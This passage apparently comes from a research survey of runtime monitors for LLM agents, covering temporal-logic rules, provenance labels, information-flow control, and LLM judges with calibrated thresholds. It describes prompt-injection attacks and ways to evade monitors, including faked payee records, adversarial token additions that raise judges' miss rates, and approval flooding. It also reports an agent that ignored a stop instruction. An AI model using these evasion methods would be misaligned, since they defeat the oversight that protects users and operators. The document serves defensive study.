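VIGIL's rules take six standard forms. For example, a rule may forbid an action, require one action before another, or require a response within a given number of events. A language model translates written instructions into these forms, and a solver checks the resulting rules against the trace. VIGIL can block a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step. It checks rules that require a later step only when the run ends.

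Li and colleagues compared four systems on 72 runs that violated written instructions and 80 that did not:

| System | Violations found (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |

Progent flagged so many benign runs because it blocks any command the instructions don't list, and they rarely list every safe one. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, all four systems found at least 95% of the violations. Linking calls is therefore an advantage only for rules that depend on more than one call. Li and colleagues also chose runs whose instructions contained an enforceable rule, which suits their system. VIGIL misses many more violations when it can't see the calls' arguments.

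The violations VIGIL misses involve steps it never records as events. In one run, the agent calls a script named secure_archive.py, which writes an unencrypted archive and immediately deletes the original file. The instructions require an integrity check between the two steps. Both steps happen inside the script, so VIGIL records only the call to it. More expressive rules wouldn't detect the missing check; the designer would have to record file operations as well as tool calls.

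False alarms can come from mistakes in translating the instructions. One set of instructions restricts *bulk* calendar changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that rescheduled a single appointment.

Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with instructions and tools that companies and open-source projects distribute for agents. It raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one case, the instructions told the agent to stop if a Databricks command-line tool was out of date, but the agent continued after the version check failed to confirm a recent enough version.

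### Rules about where data can travel

Some rules depend on connections between the places data can go, as well as on the order of calls. Suppose the user's bank statements must never leave the household. The assistant files a statement in a folder that forwards to a shared mailbox, and later sets that mailbox to forward to an outside address. Neither step sends a statement outside the household, but together they create a route from the folder to the outside address.

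The evacuation agent of Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues has the same problem with casualty records. Their monitor keeps a directed graph of computers and the open channels between them. The rule forbids any open path from a computer that holds a record to one outside the approved medical networks. The shield therefore blocks a call that would open such a path, even if no record has moved yet.

This kind of rule is hard to express in temporal logic, even with variables. If E(a, b) means that there is an open channel from a to b, a formula can rule out a one-step path to a forbidden b, E(a, b), or a two-step path to a forbidden c, E(a, b) and E(b, c). But any fixed formula covers paths only up to some maximum length, and the network may contain a longer one. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use this standard result to show that no single formula of first-order temporal logic expresses the rule for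 networks of every size.

If the network has at most N computers, a long formula covering paths of up to N − 1 steps is enough. A designer could instead list every path in the current network, but the list becomes outdated as soon as the agent opens a channel. A shortest-path search on the current map avoids both the long formula and the outdated list, and the slower checks in the tests took only about ten microseconds.

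The same search covers physical distance. A landing zone may not lie within 4 kilometers of a threat unless terrain shields it. In their example, a zone 3 kilometers away over open ground is forbidden, but one 2.5 kilometers away is allowed because its only approach runs through terrain that hides it.

The tests covered nine attacks and nine harmless runs. A monitor that checked each call on its own missed six attacks and blocked three harmless runs. The spatial check alone missed seven attacks, but combining it with checks on order, timing and text stopped all nine without blocking a harmless run. Random variations of the scenarios gave the same result. However, the same researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, so other attackers may find gaps that these tests didn't reveal.

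### Choosing a language for the rules

The facts that a rule refers to determine how expressive its language has to be:

| What the rule refers to | Example | What the language needs |
|---|---|---|
| The next call only | never send more than 500 euros at once | conditions on a name and arguments |
| The order of true-or-false facts | no transfer before a confirmation | temporal operators |
| The same item in two events | the confirmed payee must be the one paid | variables or registers |
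| Elapsed time | the confirmation is less than a day old | time limits |
| A running total | at most 500 euros per recipient per day | counters |
| Connections of any length | no route from the statements to a stranger | a search through a graph |

A language that lacks one of these can still check the rest of a rule. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues ran their temporal rules on two existing monitors. MonPoly, which supports time limits, found all six violations. The basic version of DejaVu, which does not support them, missed one: an urgent evacuation that had every required clearance but launched too late.

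Limits counted in steps also depend on how the designer divides calls into events. One call may open a channel and give a record a new location at once. If the monitor logs these facts as two successive steps, earlier approvals seem older than they are. The evacuation monitor therefore uses a single step to log everything that one call makes true.

Different rules can be written in different languages. Ferrando connects several monitors to the same agent and gives each its own features. In one experiment, a temporal monitor receives true-or-false values, such as whether an approval has been completed, and checks that approvals and backups are recent enough before the agent repairs a system. A second monitor, an ordinary program, reads the destination and text of each report but receives no information about approvals. On six unsafe and 28 safe requests, each monitor alone missed two unsafe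 requests. Together they blocked all six and none of the safe ones.

Separate features also limit the data each monitor receives. The temporal monitor never gets the report's text, which may contain passwords. It relies instead on a true-or-false value for whether the report contains a secret. In one test this value was wrong, and the other monitor caught the error because it read the text itself.

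Splitting the work this way fails if an event lacks a field that a rule needs. In another experiment, Ferrando's agent handled several incidents and needed approval for each one before sending its report. When the events included the incident's identifier, the monitors made no errors on eight requests. Without the identifier, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approved report on A, so the monitors released the unapproved report.

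## Recording where data came from and who approved it

Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs of AgentDojo's banking agent that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In one run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account listed in the user's past transactions. In the other, an email contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. A monitor that records only the names of calls records the same trace for both runs. Recording the arguments doesn't help much on its own, because neither account number looks wrong. The runs differ in the account number's *provenance*, the record of where it came from.

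### A rule about the payee

The rule that tells the two runs apart is

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known(p))

or, in words: always, for every account p, if the agent transfers money to p, then p became a known payee at some point up to now. An account becomes known when it appears in the trace as the sender or recipient in a structured record, such as an entry in the transaction history. A number in the running text of an email doesn't count.

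Kekatos and colleagues compared this rule with the general rule for committing money, which flags every payment in these recordings. They also wrote a similar rule for AgentDojo's office tasks. It flags an email unless the recipient has already appeared in a directory field, such as the participants of a meeting.

| Tasks | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
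| Banking | any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace | anything sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace | email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, the new feature removes almost half of the false alarms, but also about one in nine correct detections. The monitor now flags attacks 2.9 times as often as benign runs, up from 1.8 times.

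The benign samples are small, so the 95% interval for the 24.0% is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled the benign runs of all the models in AgentDojo's release, 700 in banking and 1,376 in workspace. The new rules removed 75 false alarms in banking and 37 in workspace, which gives p-values below one in ten billion. They could not have added any false alarms, because a run that breaks a new rule always breaks the old one too. The size of the drop, about 11 percentage points in banking and 3 in workspace, is therefore more informative than the p-values.

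### When an attacker can write to the record

The monitor computes *known* from the trace, which includes text written by strangers. Kekatos and colleagues tested this weakness by planting a line in the data the agent reads, formatted so that the monitor would treat it as a genuine record of the attacker's account or address. This reversed the verdict on 94% of the 403 banking attacks that the rule had flagged, and on 99% of the 203 workspace attacks. The line can work without fooling the language model, because only the program that extracts payees from the trace has to accept it as genuine.

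Trusting tool results and nothing else would not solve the problem, since emails also reach the agent as tool results. The researchers instead tied each value to a request. An account is known only if it arrived in the answer to a lookup that the agent made:

known(p) ↔ O (lookup(t) ∧ X result(t, p)) for some t

Here t identifies the lookup, and X means "at the next step". With this definition, the planted lines reversed no verdicts, and the rules flagged exactly as many attacks and benign runs as before.

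That result covers only the attacks they tested. An attacker who can fake a lookup, or who controls the tool that answers it, can still get an account onto the list. Genuine records can also mislead the monitor. The definition counts senders as well as recipients, so a thief could presumably become a known payee by first sending the user one euro. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, such as accepting only contacts from before the current session and requiring explicit confirmation for any new payee, but the recordings lack the fields needed to test them.

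The two definitions of *known* give the same verdicts on the original recordings. They disagree only about an account that no lookup returned but that appears in something formatted like a record. The attackers in AgentDojo were trying to fool an agent and had no monitor to evade, so a designer who compared the definitions on ordinary error rates would have no reason to prefer the safe one.

### What the recordings leave out

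Explicit approvals appear in none of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs, 6 of STAC's 483 attack chains and 2 of R-Judge's 571 records. A payee or recipient is identifiable in 39% of the AgentDojo runs, 58% of the STAC chains and 6% of the R-Judge records. None of the three collections includes real timestamps, the state of the system before and after a call, or which actions the agent can undo.

Better logging would not have produced the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes later. Users in STAC send several messages, and Kekatos and colleagues found language that grants permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

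For comparison, they looked at τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks in which the agent's instructions require it to get the user's confirmation before changing any records:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

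None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval. Users give every approval in ordinary conversation, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss them all. τ-bench has no labeled attacks, so we can't use it to measure how many attacks an approval rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues suggest building a dataset that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

They also measured what each kind of information is worth by giving the monitor progressively more of the banking traces:

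| What the monitor can use | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Verdicts reversed by a planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| … and the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| … and the lookup that returned the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| … and approvals | no data | no data | no data |
| … and times and system states | no data | no data | no data |

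The last two rows are empty because the recordings lack those fields, so nobody can use the recordings to test whether the full history would make the monitor accurate enough to block payments. The researchers propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and the data's trust domain.

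### What an approval covers

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact call, including its arguments. The approval works once and gives later calls no extra permission. If a malicious email causes the assistant to change the account number after the user has agreed, the new call doesn't match the approval, so the shield holds it.

Exact matching doesn't make the approver more careful. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that flooded the approver with requests always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited. It still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with limits such as a rate cap and a lockout after refusals. Reducing the number of requests helps only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. The paper also warns against skipping an approval because the agent reports that the call came from the user, since that report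 may be wrong.

### Labels that travel with the data

The payee rule tracks where one kind of value came from. *Information-flow control* does this for all data by labeling each item and computing a label for everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

Each label has two parts. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both items may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one report and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

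Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's response, so the basic scheme gives the response the combined label of the whole prompt. The shield then checks labels before each tool call. A call with serious consequences must have a trusted label, and a call that sends data out may send it only to permitted readers.

This is safe as long as the original labels are right. If a response depends on an untrusted email, then the prompt contained either the email or something derived from it, and every step of the derivation kept the untrusted label, so the response gets that label too. The only possible error is labeling a response untrusted when the model ignored the email, so the scheme over-approximates the influence of untrusted data.

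The guarantee covers the data in a call but not the fact that the agent made the call. If the agent pays a clinic after reading private mail, an observer may learn something about the mail from the payment alone. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because full non-interference would rule out nearly every publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret.

### How everything becomes restricted

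If the payment assistant opens one email from a stranger, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every later call, including a rent payment the user explicitly requested. Security researchers call this spread of restrictions *label creep*.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a label can only tighten. With r possible readers and t levels of trust, it can tighten at most r + t − 1 times, because each change removes a reader or lowers the trust level by at least one. With three readers and two levels, the label reaches its most restrictive value after at most four changes. Reading more data therefore never lifts a block, however trustworthy the new data is.

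Costa and colleagues measured the cost with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without any attacks. The figures are the share of tasks completed:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the loss by keeping untrusted data out of the conversation. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to send their last three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model can pass the variable to the Slack tool without reading the emails. A rule can allow this because the call and the recipient were chosen in a trusted conversation and only the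 message is untrusted.

Some tasks depend on the content of the data, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email's sender asks for one. FIDES can then pass the email to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. The designer may let a yes-or-no answer influence the next call because one bit is too little to hold an instruction, although the answer can still be false.

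Of the attacks on GPT-4o, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without label checks, and none against either agent with the checks. The checks would probably protect a deployed system less well. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, which the designer of a real system can't know in advance. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo counted as successes, including ones that changed only the agent's text and ones that the rules permitted. AgentDojo's attacks are also dated. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their tests because recent frontier models resist its attacks without any defense.

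In many of the banking tasks that FIDES fails, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. The labels alone can't distinguish these tasks from attacks, because in both cases the agent acts on text that the user didn't write.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separate planning from reading more strictly. Their system, CaMeL, comes from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

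1. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as names and dates from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter runs the program and stores with each value its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before every tool call, a rule written in Python inspects the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

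An instruction in an email can't add a step to the program, but it can change a value, for instance by making the second model extract the wrong account number. The rules in the last step are meant to catch such changes.

The strict separation makes many tasks impossible or hard to plan. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. The rerun needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may partly explain CaMeL's low score.

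Another advantage of writing the program in advance is that a model checker can examine it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's programs into finite graphs and label every value with one of four origins, from least to most suspect: the program itself, the user, an outside tool, and the second model. A value derived from others gets the most suspect of their origins. One of their rules forbids sending money if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount.

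If some path through the program breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. For example, the checker can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval, before the agent starts running it. The graph allows loops to run any number of times, so the checker also rejects some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a particular account number, can only be checked once the program runs.

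### Slowing the spread of labels

Dividing the work among several agents limits how far a label can spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this on abstract tasks, without language models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to the agents that needed it, because any agent that relays data also picks up its label. Adding agents also helped, but in densely connected systems the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left some calls needlessly restricted.

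Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that the model didn't use. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs were used from the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of the text. The paper proves that an input with no attention path to the output can't affect it, at least for small changes to the input. But models give nearly every input some attention, and an input that gets very little can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns a threshold from labeled examples and accepts a chosen rate of misses.

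At a rate of about 1%, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them and let no attack through. The 1% rate holds on average for calls that resemble the examples, but attackers have good reason to write emails that don't. Even perfect tracking would leave most labels in place, because only 12% to 14% of inputs in the open-source programs studied had no effect on the output.

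Kravchenko and colleagues keep the cautious labels and give the agent ways to work around them. An agent that has to read a public bug report can start a copy of itself, which reads the report and returns only a ticket number, a severity level and a component from a fixed list. The system then discards the copy and its untrusted conversation. If the designer trusts answers in this format, the original agent keeps its permissions. A planted instruction can still make the copy return the wrong severity. When a shield blocks a call, it also lists what would make the call acceptable, such as a missing earlier step or an approval.

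In 1,320 runs on two benchmarks, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. On the office-work benchmark, one model completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without the copies and 35% without the lists of remedies. Two setups based on FIDES completed 36% to 46% of tasks there, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because the setups had no rules for much of what the benchmark tests, such as sending a document to exactly the right person.

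Labels can also reduce how often people have to approve actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tests agents that ask for approval only when a call fails a label check. These agents needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels and completed as many tasks.

### Whether a judge uses the source

All of these systems check provenance with ordinary code. If the labeler is a language model, it may receive the source of an instruction and ignore it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of proposed tool calls. Both cases in a pair contain the same call, instruction and unrelated text. In one, the instruction comes from the user and the unrelated text from a tool. In the other, the sources are swapped, so nobody with authority asked for the call.

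Ray had three small language models rate the risk of each call and measured how often the unauthorized version got the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. A judge that reads only the call must score 0.5.

| Size of the judge (parameters) | Rated the unauthorized call higher | Tied | Rated it lower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
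| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

The two smaller models had the information they needed but mostly gave both versions the same rating. The largest model nearly always ranked the pair correctly, but a shield has to check one call at a time against a fixed threshold, which may not fall between the two ratings.

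## Features judged by a language model

No short program can tell whether an email contains personal data. A pattern search finds account numbers and dates of birth but not "my neighbor is back in the hospital". For predicates like this, the labeler has to be a trained classifier or a language model, and it will sometimes be wrong.

A designer can give a language model the whole log and the rule, and ask whether the log breaks the rule. Alternatively, the designer can ask the model only which predicates are true at each step, and have a program check whether that sequence breaks the rule.

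### Labels from a model, order from a program

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, take the second approach in a system called TRAC. At each step, the labeler returns the set of predicates that are true. A program then replaces the rule with a new formula that describes what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. This is called *progression*, and it works as follows:

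- A predicate becomes "true" if the labeler reported it, and "false" otherwise.
- "Next φ" becomes φ.
- "Eventually φ" becomes "the progression of φ, or eventually φ".
- "Always φ" becomes "the progression of φ, and always φ".

Their example is a rule that an agent must pick something up and put something down at a later step:

F (pickup ∧ X F putdown)

where X means "at the next step". Suppose the agent does nothing relevant at step 1, picks up a box at step 2 and puts it down at step 3:

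| Step | Labels | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | F (pickup ∧ X F putdown) |
| 2 | pickup | F putdown |
| 3 | putdown | nothing more, because the rule is satisfied |

At step 2, progression first gives

(true ∧ F putdown) ∨ F (pickup ∧ X F putdown).

The second half requires another pickup followed by a putdown. Any run that satisfies it includes a putdown, so the whole formula reduces to "eventually putdown". At step 3 that becomes "true or eventually putdown", which simplifies to true. A rule that starts with "always" becomes false in the same way at the first step that violates it.

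An operator can read the remaining formula to see what is still missing. A designer can also add a rule without rebuilding a state machine.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are sound. If TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can break it. But the theorem assumes that the labeler never reports a false predicate or omits a true one. If the labeler misses the pickup at step 2, the formula does not change, and the putdown at step 3 has no effect.

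Since a single wrong label can produce a final verdict, a variant of TRAC restarts the rule after every verdict. Restarting can change what a rule means. For example, "No transfer until the user confirms" is satisfied as soon as the user confirms. The variant then restarts the rule and flags the next transfer, even though the user has confirmed. The designer can avoid this by writing "always, if a transfer is waiting, the payment is confirmed". No finite run can permanently satisfy this rule, so a confirmation doesn't trigger a restart.

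### Comparison with models that judge the whole log

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in three simulated environments: a logistics puzzle with one truck and 20 packages, a cooking game and a set of science experiments. The logs came from several language-model agents that had instructions such as "package 3 should be delivered before package 2" and sometimes broke them.

Models from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the logs against the rules in plain English. Some also received examples of compliance and violation, and some received the true predicates at every step. TRAC used the same models only as labelers. The researchers computed F1 over 40 runs. Missed violations and false alarms both lower this score.

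TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with small labelers, it beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true predicates didn't reliably help them, so their errors probably came mainly from reasoning about sequences rather than recognizing single events.

The comparison favors TRAC in one respect, because the researchers computed the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. An error in translating a rule into logic would therefore count against the judges but not against TRAC. The models are also well behind today's best, so the gap may now be smaller.

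The labelers had these accuracies:

| Labeler | Logistics | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Five larger models | 78–79% | 98–99% | 98–99% |

Larger models barely helped in the logistics puzzle, possibly because some of its predicates, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier steps. A labeler can also have high accuracy and still miss many of the steps where a predicate is true. If a predicate is true at 2% of steps, a labeler that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but misses all of them.

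Alamdari and colleagues tested reasoning about sequences separately by generating logs of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer. Models had to decide whether a log satisfied a rule, and guessing would be right half the time. The simple rule had the form "A, and later B", while the complex one combined 16 possible sequences of events.

| What the researchers increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
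|---|---|---|
| Gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and ended near chance, while frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | smaller models declined | frontier models declined too |
| Number of facts per step | smaller models declined, while frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too |

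Wording the rule more precisely, or adding its logical formula, didn't reliably help the judges. TRAC wasn't part of these tests, because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. The judges had no tools, so the results don't apply to a model that writes a short program to search the log. Such a model would divide the work much as TRAC does.

### Predicates that a model can judge

TRAC leaves the choice of predicates to the designer. For agents that use websites, *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) derives them from policy documents. GPT-4o extracts rules that contain two types of predicate. *Action predicates* describe what the agent is about to do, such as deleting data or buying a product, and *state predicates* describe the circumstances, such as whether the user has confirmed the deletion. When the agent proposes an action, the ShieldAgent system retrieves only the rules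 for that action and uses a set of tools to decide whether each state predicate in them is true.

Vague predicates are hard to label consistently, so GPT-4o rewrites vague rules until ShieldAgent can observe every predicate in them. Chen and colleagues compare vector representations of the predicates to decide which rules to rewrite first. A predicate that closely resembles many others is probably too general.

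Each rule also has a learned weight, because some extracted rules are inaccurate or less important. ShieldAgent compares two cases, one where the agent takes the action and one where it doesn't. It gives each case a probability proportional to e^w, where w is the total weight of the rules obeyed in that case, and allows the action if the first probability minus the second is at least some threshold.

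Suppose the only rule requires confirmation before a deletion and has weight 2. If the user hasn't confirmed, deleting breaks the rule and scores e⁰ = 1, while not deleting scores e² ≈ 7.4. The probabilities are 12% and 88%, so the difference is −0.76, and with a threshold of zero the monitor blocks the deletion. If a tool wrongly reports a confirmation, deleting and not deleting both obey the rule, so the difference is zero and the deletion goes ahead, because the weights account for uncertainty about the rules but not about whether the labels are correct.

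ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%, on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from attacks on web agents.

Nikolaou and colleagues mention TemporalGuard, a 2026 system by Cohen and colleagues that uses a past-time temporal logic to enforce rules about what has happened so far in a conversation.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for jailbreaks in which a user tries to talk a model out of its restrictions over several messages. The monitor turns the conversation into true-or-false propositions about the user's current message, the model's reply or the conversation so far, and checks temporal rules over them. A proposition may record that an objective from an earlier message is still active. Because the labeler accounts for earlier messages, the rules need only the temporal operators "eventually" and "next". But this makes labeling harder,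 because the labeler has to keep track of events that may be many messages apart, which the judges had trouble doing in the tests with growing gaps.

VIGIL, the monitor that links tool calls through shared values, uses a model only to draft the rules. Ordinary code labels the events. It recognizes common commands, parses scripts and reads the arguments. The model may refer only to actions, argument names and values that occur in the run, and VIGIL reports any clause it can't match to them. Li and colleagues removed parts of this system to measure what they contribute:

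| Version | Violations found (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69 | 8 |
| Without the arguments of calls | 46 | 13 |
| Without a structured form for drafting rules | 65 | 10 |

Without arguments, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9% and precision from 89.6% to 78.0%. This version did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole log, so a fallible judge with more information can outperform a program that checks order perfectly.

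### How label errors add up

Suppose a labeler misses 5% of violations and an agent takes 20 steps. If every step is a violation, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each step has only a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, it is

1 − (1 − 0.1 · 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 10%.

Ray gives the general formula for the probability of missing at least one violation in H steps, 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ, where q is the probability that a step is a violation and β is the miss rate. The formula assumes independent steps. Whether one step is a violation must not affect whether another is, a miss at one step must not make a miss at another more likely, and blocking a call must not affect later calls.

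A language model's errors probably break the independence assumption, because a model that misreads a phrase once is likely to misread it again. If all 20 steps in a run are violations, the chance of at least one miss is 5% when the labeler misses either all of them or none, and 100% when no run contains more than one miss. If one step in ten is a violation, the chance can't exceed 10% however the errors are related, because the expected number of misses is 20 · 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.1.

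False blocks also accumulate over a run. If the monitor wrongly blocks 3% of compliant steps and its errors are independent, it interrupts 46% of compliant 20-step runs at least once.

Errors in permissions can do more damage because they last. Under a rule that uses "once confirmed", a single false confirmation permits transfers for the rest of the run. If the labeler mistakes 1% of ordinary messages for a confirmation, the chance of at least one false confirmation in 50 messages is about 39%. The error may occur long before anyone attempts a transfer.

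A second judge can catch violations the first misses if the shield blocks a call whenever either judge flags it. Suppose each judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of compliant calls. Together they miss between 0% and 5% of violations and wrongly flag between 3% and 6% of compliant calls, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. A second judge that uses a similar model may add little because it may repeat the first judge's mistakes.

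### Judges that give a risk score

A judge can also return a score, which lets the designer choose the balance between misses and false blocks. Ray asked 23 judges to rate the risk of 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ray computed each judge's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen user task, with ties counting as half. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every attack scored higher than every user task.

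The judges' AUCs ranged from .660 to .858, and larger models weren't consistently better. None of the judges was significantly better than Gemma 2 9B, which had an AUC of .813. The samples were too small to show that any two judges were equally good.

These scores partly reflect what the judges could read, which was only the instructions, without the conversation or the source. Some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests, and no judge can separate requests that look identical, as the mixed-group argument implies. On 60 tool calls that Ray wrote and labeled, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reached .98 and the 32-billion version reached .998.

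A judge's performance can also vary with the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among those 60 calls, with 9% false blocks. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the attacks, with 10% false blocks.

### Setting the threshold from examples

*Conformal calibration* is a way of choosing the threshold that limits the miss rate without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. Let τ be the highest acceptable miss rate:

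1. Have the judge score n known violations.
2. Multiply n + 1 by τ and round down to get k.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of these scores, and block every call that scores at least that much.

With 99 known violations and a limit of 5%, k is 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold.

The proof assumes that the new violation is *exchangeable* with the known ones, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 violations is equally likely. If no scores are tied, the new violation's score is then equally likely to have any rank. The shield misses the new violation only if its score is among the k lowest, which has probability k/(n + 1) ≤ τ.

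The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples and new violations, so a shield that misses 5% of all violations may still miss every violation of some rare type. The guarantee also does not limit false blocks.

If there are too few known violations, k is zero and the shield blocks everything. It then misses nothing, so the guarantee holds but is useless. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 known violations. Ray split AgentDojo's 35 attacks in half for calibration and testing, which left fewer than 19 in each half, so all 23 judges blocked everything at that limit.

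Looser limits on missed attacks worked somewhat better. With a 10% limit, Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks. With a 20% limit, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the test couldn't confirm that the miss rate was within the limit.

Longer runs need more examples. To keep the risk of any miss in a 20-step run below 5%, Ray divides the limit by 20, which gives 0.25% per step and requires at least 399 known violations. A designer can instead calibrate on whole runs, recording the lowest score of any violation in each run. As few as 19 runs can then give a nontrivial threshold, but the recorded runs have to be exchangeable with future ones.

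### When someone alters the judge's input

Exchangeability fails if attackers adapt their text to the judge. Ray tested this by making the same 16-token addition to the text of all 35 attacks, leaving their correct labels unchanged. Eleven judges scored the attacks before and after, and any score of at least 50 counted as a block. The miss rates changed as follows:

| Judge | Change in miss rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
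|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | +60.0 | 39.4 to 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +57.1 | 37.2 to 77.1 |
| Command A | +51.4 | 28.7 to 74.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +48.6 | 27.2 to 69.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +48.6 | 25.7 to 71.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +45.7 | 22.3 to 69.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +37.1 | 16.0 to 58.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +20.0 | 2.7 to 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.6 | −7.9 to 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −11.4 | −28.6 to 5.7 |
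| Claude Opus 4.5 | −14.3 | −29.8 to 1.2 |

The increase is statistically significant for the first eight judges. The sample is too small to tell whether the addition affected the other three. A judge that resists one fixed addition may still be vulnerable to others. Claude Opus 4.5's miss rate rose by 28 points on attacks it had previously flagged when Ray chose the most effective of several additions.

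Calibration can allow for such attacks only if the designer has verified an upper limit on how much they can raise the miss rate at any threshold. Ray subtracts that limit from the acceptable miss rate before calibrating. If the acceptable rate is 5% and the limit is 20 percentage points, the shield has to block everything. Experiments like this one can't establish an upper limit, because an attacker may find a more effective addition.

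Rules that don't use the judge are unaffected. For example, an altered email can't change the running total behind a spending cap. But code that extracts features from text can still be fooled, as the planted payee records showed.

### Acting on several possible labels

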